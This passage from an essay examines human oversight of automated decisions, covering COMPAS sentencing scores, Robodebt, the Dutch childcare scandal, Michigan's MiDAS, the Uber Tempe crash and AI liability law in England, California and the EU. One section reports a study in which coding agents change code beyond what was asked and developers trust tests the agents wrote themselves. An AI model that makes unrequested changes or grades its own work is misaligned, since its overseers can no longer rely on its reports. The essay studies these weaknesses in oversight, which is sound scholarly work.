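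That conclusion now looks too sweeping. Green himself mentions the evidence from Allegheny County, and the Danish recruiters also improved on the machine. But his second argument does not depend on reviewers being useless. If a law permits a risky system only if a person checks it, officials may stop asking whether the system is good enough to use at all.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult the scores when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that using a score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors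 and fairness remain.

The dilemma is not quite as sharp as Green suggests, because a judge could treat a score as one consideration among many. It would then tip a few close cases without deciding any case on its own. His better point is that people often do not notice how much a score influences them, so a judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same is weak evidence.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people using a system. After the Detroit arrest, the three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the police for how they had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had introduced a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the US city with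 the largest share of Black residents. It seems fair to blame both the detective and those who introduced the system. Unlike the loan clerk, the detective could have looked for other evidence, but the detective's carelessness does not excuse the people who chose a system that was nearly always wrong.

### Green's remedy and its problems

Green proposes that government agencies should have to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first write a public justification for using the algorithm, covering several questions:

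1. whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, which is his view of face recognition by police
2. how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair
3. whether experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use it, show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve
4. how the agency will monitor its staff's use of the algorithm afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities

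The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This would sensibly put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, since they can test it and the clerk cannot. The experiments are harder to rely on, because staff who know they are in a trial may be more careful than they will be six months later, and no trial of the Allegheny program would have included a fault that nobody knew about. Green's fourth requirement addresses part of this problem, but only after the system has started to affect people.

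Another objection is that the proposal requires more proof for people using an algorithm than for people working alone. Where the evidence is unclear, Green would leave the decision to people. But judges and caseworkers without algorithms also make mistakes and discriminate, and an agency might reject a program that would have reduced the harm. He replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still be reformed in other ways, which is true, but someone has to carry out those reforms.

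A council may approve a bad system because few of the people it affects come to the meeting, and the vote could make the system seem more trustworthy than it is, which Green fears a reviewer can also do. He acknowledges that getting the public properly involved is an unsolved problem. His proposal also covers only government, so it would not have stopped Cigna, although a regulator could demand similar tests from insurers and banks.

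### Supervising AI agents

Reviewing is different again when a machine carries out a long series of actions instead of giving one result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), all at Microsoft, describe interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced software developers who use AI agents to write code. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft.

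The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and broke the work into small pieces. This resembles the agenda that Baum and colleagues recommend for supervising agents, though some developers accepted the default settings. Few watched an agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed its record of actions. A common warning sign was that the agent was taking unusually long.

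Afterwards they had more code to check than they could easily read, and they had not written it themselves. If they asked the agent to fix one thing, it might change others, so they felt they had to review everything again. One developer still read and approved every line because colleagues depended on knowing what the code did. Others used shortcuts:

- **Judging the plan.** If the plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
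- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed its tests, they treated it as correct.
- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries and selected parts of the code for anything odd.
- **Deferring.** When they did not know a programming language or tool well, they tended to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some are safer than others. Tests that a person has written or carefully checked can provide independent information, much like the county records in Allegheny. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding could affect both. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

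The study describes what developers reported doing and doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Most of their tasks were small, which partly explains why they did not watch the agents closely. Longer tasks would make shortcuts more tempting and mistakes harder to trace. The developers were also experts who could read the code when they needed to, which would not be true of most people who supervise agents in other kinds of work.

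A bank might one day have an AI agent handle loan applications from start to finish. A clerk would approve the agent's plan to collect the applicant's records, add up her debts, compare them with her income and write to her. The plan is sound, but the agent later counts a debt the applicant has already repaid, and the clerk may never look at that step. Requiring the agent to confirm each debt with the lender before refusing anyone would be more likely to catch the error than reading the plan more carefully.

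## Official inquiries into large failures

Workplace records show what reviewers did but rarely what their managers knew. Official investigators can often find out, because they can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents. The royal commission on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded money back from people on benefits, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

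### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australians on unemployment benefit or student support declare their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls as they earn more. The Department of Human Services had long compared these declarations with the yearly totals that employers send to the tax office. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, because the person may have earned the money while not on benefits. So staff picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details.

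Robodebt began with trials in 2015, and the government planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains the method. The department told people to account for the mismatch online. If someone did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year.

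In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a financial year, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit for the second half. She truthfully declares no earnings while on benefit, so she owes nothing. Under the income test of the time, as Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, sets it out, she could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Beyond that she would lose 50 cents for each dollar up to A$250 and 60 cents for each dollar above it. The program would then have worked as follows:

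1. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year, which is 13 fortnights at A$1,000.
2. The program divided this by 26 and got A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 she spent on benefit.
3. On earnings of A$500 she would lose nothing for the first A$62, A$94 for the next A$188 and A$150 for the last A$250. The program therefore treated her as overpaid by A$244 a fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights this came to A$3,172, and a 10% penalty raised the bill to A$3,489.20.

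The only mistake is in the second step. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the program would have put all the earnings in the first half of the year and found no debt.

Deanna Amato's case was much the same. She worked full time for the first six months of a financial year and then became a student on benefits. The department demanded A$2,754. After she sued, it recalculated the overpayment as A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

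Few people on benefits had the steady earnings that the method assumed. Among recipients with earnings, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who analysed benefit records for the commission. People with uneven earnings may also have declared too little, so these figures do not show that 95% of the debts were false. The government later cancelled the averaged debts wholesale, so the share that were false will probably never be known.

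### How people could object

Robodebt shifted the task of finding evidence from staff, who had previously had to establish that a debt existed, to recipients, who had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

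The department made it hard for people to ask questions. Its staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. Many people never received their letters. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Amato did not know about her debt until the department seized her tax refund, because the letters had gone to an old address.

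People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed each ruling in that person's case but kept averaging everybody else's earnings. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but that would have risked a more authoritative ruling. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily cite them.

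### Who could have stopped it

Unlike the lift manufacturer in Matthias's example, Australian officials could predict what their system would do, because government lawyers had warned them. In 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, under which benefits depend on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation, and he agreed that they should work on it. The proposal that reached the Cabinet did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

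By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials gave him the 2014 legal advice but falsely told him that the department had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. His report in April concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used it to answer critics for more than two years. An outside law firm advised in a draft of August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

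The department also avoided a ruling when it could. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Both sides agreed to the orders that ended Amato's case in November 2019. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the judge wrote there was "no probative material" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. By then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

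So people were in control of Robodebt throughout. The philosophers' tracing condition requires someone who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it, and several officials seem to have come close to meeting it. But everything that should have made them act on this knowledge failed. A more attentive clerk could have corrected individual debts, as the old compliance officers did, but could not have changed the rule.

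### Who answered for Robodebt, and what the government paid

In July 2023 the royal commission passed information about six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC decided in April 2024 to take no action (NACC 2026). Its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer then decided that there should be an investigation. In March 2026 the NACC published its finding that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department's staff during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

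Neither official will be prosecuted. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was too little admissible evidence, and criminal courts cannot use key admissions that people made to the investigators. A separate disciplinary inquiry found in 2024 that a former head of the Department of Human Services had breached the public service's rules 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. Both inquiries addressed narrower questions than whether somebody deserves blame for Robodebt. The NACC looked for corruption in a few specific events, and a person can be careless about thousands of false debts without being corrupt.

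The government paid in stages:

| Date | Payment |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | The government announces that it will cancel the averaged debts, A$1.751 billion in total, and refund what people have already paid, which comes to A$746 million for about 381,000 people |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a first settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, which people receive in 2022 |
| June 2026 | The court approves a further A$475 million in compensation |
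| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected period for fixed payments from the second settlement |
| Mid-2028 | Expected start of payments to people who chose an individual assessment |

The first settlement mostly covered interest on money the government should never have taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Lawyers reopened it in 2024 because the royal commission had uncovered evidence that officials tried to mislead investigators, and the government agreed to pay a larger sum in 2025. Without the inquiry, the victims would probably have received nothing more.

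Based on the expected payment dates in Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a person who received a false debt in 2016 and wants an individual assessment may wait 12 years. The sums are also modest. The applicants and the company that funded their lawsuit proposed to set aside A$403.55 million of the compensation for victims' claims, according to the Federal Court of Australia (2025). Shared among the roughly 125,000 registered claimants reported in The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), that would average about A$3,200 each, though some will get much more than others.

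Victims had to register by May 2026 to receive anything from the second settlement. The notices went out by post, email, text message or government online account, much the same channels through which many people had missed their debt letters. Many of the about 450,000 people affected by the scheme may therefore have missed out on compensation for the same reason they were wrongly billed.

Officials had also been calculating income unlawfully for decades without Robodebt. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, they sometimes divided the pay evenly over the days it covered. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* reports an official estimate that this could affect 5.3 million debts going back more than 30 years, for which the government proposed payments of up to A$600. The High Court of Australia settled the correct method only in June 2026, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social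 Services* (2026). If the records do not show when someone earned the money, it counts in the fortnight they received it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their entitlement later. From 2013 the tax office, which ran the scheme, used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores and could demand documents. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score and that the staff were not told why a score was high.

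The score only selected people for checks, and what officials did next caused the ruin. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the whole allowance. For example, if a mother received €10,000 for childcare that cost €12,000 but could prove that she had paid only €1,800 of her €2,000 share, the office would demand the full €10,000 back. The office also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable repayment plan. Fraud teams sometimes stopped the allowances of hundreds of families at once because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare.

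Parents who objected often did not know which document was missing, and officials withheld papers from their files. Those who went to court usually lost. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the tax office could consider the parents' circumstances. As in Australia, officials had been warned. In 2017 one of the tax office's lawyers advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that year.

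A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and judges. The government resigned in January 2021. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state is immune from prosecution.

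The government promised €30,000 to each recognised victim. Tens of thousands of people applied, and the compensation office could not keep up. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, but many with larger losses were still waiting for a full assessment. They had to submit evidence of jobs, homes and relationships lost a decade earlier to the same state that had ruined them over missing papers. A flat payment spares people most of that work but is too small for those who lost the most.

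### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it could make errors by spreading a worker's income evenly over a quarter. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when she truthfully claimed benefits.

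MiDAS went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. It sent workers a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not answer within ten days, or chose the wrong answers, the system recorded fraud without anyone deciding that they had lied. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take both from wages and tax refunds.

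The state later reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015, when it stopped issuing them automatically. Of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 made with some staff involvement, 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud, or 70%, were false.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that the staff did some good, although they may simply have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, staff who were wrong about fraud nearly half the time were a poor safeguard. A rule requiring a person to be involved in every accusation would have left about 10,000 false accusations in place, and Green worries about this kind of false reassurance.

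Victims filed a class action against the agency in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late, and then that people could not claim damages from it for violations of their constitutional rights. The Michigan Supreme Court did not reject the second argument until July 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. It had already refunded about $21 million. No official who had approved the design contributed any of the money.

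### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute anyone, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not provided for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The software calculated that a collision was imminent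 only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that seldom fails. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

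In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death, so the company paid compensation while its employee bore the criminal responsibility.

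The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which many people blamed the operators for failing to notice an open valve. The operators thought the valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close.

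Vasquez is a harder case than those operators because she could have watched the road, and a driver who did would probably have had time to brake. It seems fair to blame her, but her job required hours of watching a machine that almost never needed her, which people do badly. Uber had also removed both the colleague who might have kept her alert and the braking system that might have stopped the car. Elish's idea can still apply to someone who is partly at fault, if she carried more of the blame than her share of control. Vasquez almost certainly did, since she was the only person convicted.

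In the benefits cases there was often no safety driver to blame, because the systems were meant to remove staff. Suspicion fell instead on the people who had been wronged. Australian ministers insisted that they were recovering taxpayers' money from undeserving people, and Michigan recorded its victims as fraudsters.

### What carries over to modern AI

Most of these failures had little to do with artificial intelligence as people now use the term. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and MiDAS applied fixed rules. The Dutch scoring program and Uber's image recognition learned from data, but people wrote the Dutch rule that reclaimed whole allowances and chose Uber's one-second pause before braking.

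Victims may find it easier to get redress for errors made by simple rules than for those made by modern AI. Amato could see the error in her debt as soon as she compared the dates. Because the same error ran through every averaged debt, the government could concede one legal point and refund 381,000 people. A neural network's errors may be scattered, with two people who have identical earnings getting different results and nobody able to explain why. A court that finds one of the results wrong may learn nothing about the other. Bulk refunds would be much harder, and each victim might have to prove her own case.

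The reversed burden of proof is the feature that carries over most directly to AI systems. Normally, whoever claims that a debt exists has to prove it. All three benefits systems made the citizen disprove it, and treated silence or a missing receipt as an admission. Automation made this far more harmful, because it made accusations easier to issue without making them easier to answer. The Australian department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. A modern AI system could read payslips and write a politer letter, but the recipient would still have to find five-year-old records.

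Under Robodebt, people had to repay money before anyone had properly examined their objections, so officials had little reason to hurry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran the scheme, stop recovering disputed debts during a review unless the law expressly allows it. It also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions that would provide a clear route to review and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

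Publishing the rules would have worked well against Robodebt, since any welfare lawyer could have spotted the division by 26 in an afternoon. But she could learn almost nothing from a neural network's numerical weights. An office that uses a neural network would have to publish something else, such as how often the network's results are wrong when staff check a random sample against payslips. It would have to do this check before sending bills.

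## Liability rules that determine who must pay

Governments eventually paid victims of Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare scandal because the systems and the decisions were their own. Someone harmed by a company's AI system has to work out which company to sue, and then find a legal ground, beyond the harm itself, on which that company must pay.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* on 7 July 2026. This legal statement examines the possible grounds of liability for harm that AI causes without anyone intending it, and concludes that existing law can deal with AI without a special statute. It does not bind courts, but judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements, and very few AI cases have reached English courts. It excludes data protection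 and the use of AI by public authorities, so it would not cover an English case like Robodebt.

### Four grounds for making someone pay

Companies that build and use AI mostly settle by contract who bears which losses. The bank's contract might, for example, require the software company to reimburse it for losses from wrong scores, up to one year's fees. That clause does not help the loan applicant, because she has no contract with the software company, and the bank turned her down before making one with her.

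Without a contract, a victim normally has to prove negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have, and so caused foreseeable harm. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a careless user of AI will often be liable, as will the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, is less likely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

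The loan applicant also faces a limit on negligence claims that applies whether or not AI is involved. English courts rarely award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who lost the money. A lender that refuses an applicant has usually taken on very little responsibility towards them.

People with physical injuries are in a better position. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of software that reads medical scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer could not then simply blame the doctor who was supposed to check, which seems fair given how often people in experiments followed wrong advice. A court would ask whether the defendant chose and tested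 the system with reasonable care, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. But if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict, the claim may fail, leaving the patient in much the same position as the executive in Matthias's lift.

Employers must also pay for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability does not extend to software, because only a natural or legal person can commit a wrong. A hospital pays if its radiologist carelessly overlooks a tumour, but if a program overlooks it, the patient has to find a person who was careless in choosing, building or supervising the program. An employer that replaces staff with software may therefore avoid liability it used to have. Hospitals are less able to do this because they cannot delegate their duty to patients. In the taskforce's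 view, a hospital trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. The patient would probably still have to show that at least the developer had been careless.

If an AI system writes something defamatory and a person checks it before publication, that person is liable as an editor. Whittaker, who advised the drafters, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a business that skips this check will most likely still be liable as a commercial publisher, and that several common defences will be unavailable to it.

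Strict product liability does not require a contract with the victim or proof that anybody was careless. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer must pay for death, personal injury or damage to private property caused by a defective product. But the Act covers goods, which probably do not include software on its own. A patient injured by a surgical robot with a faulty program can claim under the Act, but someone injured by following a medical app's advice probably cannot.

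If none of these grounds applies, the loss "lies where it falls", so the victim bears it. This can happen even when the system is good. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 30 cancers in every 1,000 and the hospital replaces them with software that misses 20. Buying the software was sensible and nobody was careless, so the 20 patients whose cancers it misses have no claim in negligence.

Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that people had asked about this kind of "liability gap" during the consultation. He also pointed out that in practice there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI. The 20 patients could sue that user, but they would still have no reason why the user should pay.

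### Proof, and machines that act unexpectedly

In negligence, the victim normally has to show that she would have been unharmed but for the defendant's carelessness. It may be impossible to reconstruct why an opaque system gave one answer rather than another. English courts have dealt with similar problems. If a defendant's own failure caused the gap in the evidence, a judge can treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Courts might do the same when a developer should have logged a system's inputs but did not.

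Asbestos cases provide another precedent. Where nobody could tell which of several employers had exposed a worker to the fibres that caused his cancer, the courts accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that judges might take a similar approach to AI whose workings nobody can reconstruct. For this reason, Lavy considers the causation gap more theoretical than real, though he accepts that the law may remain uncertain until courts decide such cases.

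A company might also argue that the machine made the harmful choice. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Whether they were foreseeable depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. It compares AI with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

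The outcome then depends largely on how a court describes the "kind" of act. Nobody at the software company could have foreseen that the system would give this applicant a score of 31, but anyone could have foreseen that a system working from old records would sometimes count repaid debts. The broader description seems right because developers can take precautions against that general type of error. A court might still choose the narrower one if a system did something very unusual. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, warned in the consultation that victims would face a "justice gap" if a court decided that a system's own learning had broken the chain of causation.

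California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Legislators passed the bill, AB 316, as a precaution. No court had yet tested the defence, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill.

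In a hypothetical case from the analysis, a company skips safety tests on its software for self-driving cars. A car comes to an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The company can no longer claim that the AI's "decision" was an independent cause, but the pedestrian still has to show flaws in the design or testing. The company can still argue that the accident was unforeseeable, or that the carmaker was partly to blame for leaving out a manual override, which could reduce the compensation it owes.

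The final text expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault. It therefore does not support the objection from TechNet, a network of technology executives, that the bill would create strict liability by ruling out arguments about foreseeability and user error. A more plausible criticism is that the law does too little. A company that may not say "the AI did it by itself" may still say "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", so a jury could hear much the same defense. The law also gives victims no new claim and no help in finding out what happened inside the system.

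### The EU's product liability rules

The EU avoids much of this argument by making liability strict. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive and will cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, except free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

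Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. So the manufacturer of Matthias's lift probably could not excuse a dangerous fault by saying that the program had changed itself, as long as the manufacturer could still update it. But the executive would get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

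Suppose a man in Ireland buys a heart monitor for his wrist from an online shop in 2027. A company outside the EU makes the monitor, and its AI program is meant to warn him of dangerous heart rhythms. After an update, the program treats one of these rhythms as normal. He gets no warning and has a stroke. His claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The stroke is a personal injury, so he can claim for lost earnings and the cost of care. He can claim for pain as far as Irish law allows, but not for the price of the monitor.
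2. He can sue the manufacturer. Because it is outside the EU, he can also sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, he can sue the company that stored and posted the monitor. If another company wrote the faulty program, he can sue that company too.
3. If he cannot identify any liable company in the EU, he can ask the shop. It has one month to name one, or its own supplier, and otherwise becomes liable itself.
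4. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the monitor was defective.
5. Otherwise he has to prove the defect and its link to the stroke. The court presumes a defect if the monitor broke mandatory safety rules against that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes the link if strokes are typical of such a defect.
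6. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The last will probably matter most for AI, because a monitor that stays silent is not obviously malfunctioning. The presumption about safety rules will be less useful at first, since the AI Act's duties for systems inside regulated products do not apply until August 2028. Until then, the man would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, if the monitor counts as one.

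The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose only with the update, because it controlled the update. A doctor's carelessness does not reduce the patient's compensation, though the patient's own carelessness might. The manufacturer has a stronger defence if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular types of product.

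This defence could become a large loophole for AI, since no one knows how to find every error in a neural network. But it should fail if a test on ordinary patients' heart recordings would have revealed the error, because the knowledge existed and the manufacturer did not use it.

### The loan refusal

None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover losing a loan or paying more for one elsewhere, even though the score was wrong and the software counts as a product. If the refusal made her clinically ill, her illness would be a type of harm the directive covers, but she would still have to show that the scoring program was unsafe, which is difficult to argue about a credit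 score.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 might also have helped the applicant. It covered claims based on fault and left national law to decide which kinds of loss counted. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The applicant would still have had to prove fault and a loss for which her country allows compensation, so the directive would have helped her with evidence but not guaranteed her a payment.

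She may have a better claim under the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by breaches such as keeping inaccurate records. The product liability directive does not affect that right.

British product law may soon resemble the EU's. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes to extend strict liability to software and AI systems, including downloaded ones. It would also add online marketplaces and fulfilment companies to those who may have to pay, and introduce a presumption of defect for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The main proposals would cover more kinds of damage, such as corrupted data, but they do not mention a lost loan. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to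 legislate, so pure software will probably remain outside the Act until at least 2028.

### Many companies, one harm

When several companies contribute to a system, a victim may have too many possible defendants and no clear culprit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this the "many hands" problem, in which a company causes a bad outcome but so many people took part that no individual is clearly responsible.

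Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that the way engineers build machine-learning systems allows a court to sort out the hands. Before a system learns anything, somebody has to choose what it should optimise, and other people make further choices later. Hilbert divides these choices into five layers, numbered from zero. They fit the loan example fairly well:

| Layer | What people choose | In the loan example |
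|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise | The software company decides to predict who will repay |
| 1. Training | The data, design and corrections | The company trains the system on records that list some repaid debts as unpaid |
| 2. Deployment | Where to use it, on whom and with what safeguards | The bank scores every applicant and shows its clerks no reasons |
| 3. Use | What to ask of it | The clerk submits the woman's details |
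| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The bank never checks whether the debts behind its refusals were real |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was really that party's, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. A party's share grows with how specifically it intended the result. He compares an AI system to a die. The maker of a die that can land on only one face has chosen the result, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the odds. If a rare run of identical rolls would cause damage, a clear warning about it could shift responsibility from the maker to the person who rolls.

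This checklist is useful and undermines the excuse that nobody chose the particular output, but it does not show that somebody is always at fault. A choice is negligent only if the person making it should have known better, and Hilbert grades responsibility partly by what each party knew or should have known. If everyone in the table was careful, a negligence claim fails even though each of them made a choice. His argument works better for strict liability, because it shows that there is always somebody on whom lawmakers could impose it.

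Hilbert also accepts that working out the shares is hard. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that in a system of many AI agents, a chain of responsibility may have no unique, logical end. If agents from five companies act on one another's messages, a judge using Hilbert's method could list each company's choices but might still not know how to divide the damages. Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share and must prove any claim that it owes less. The companies, which have more of the evidence, would then have to work out the shares.

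### When the liable company cannot pay

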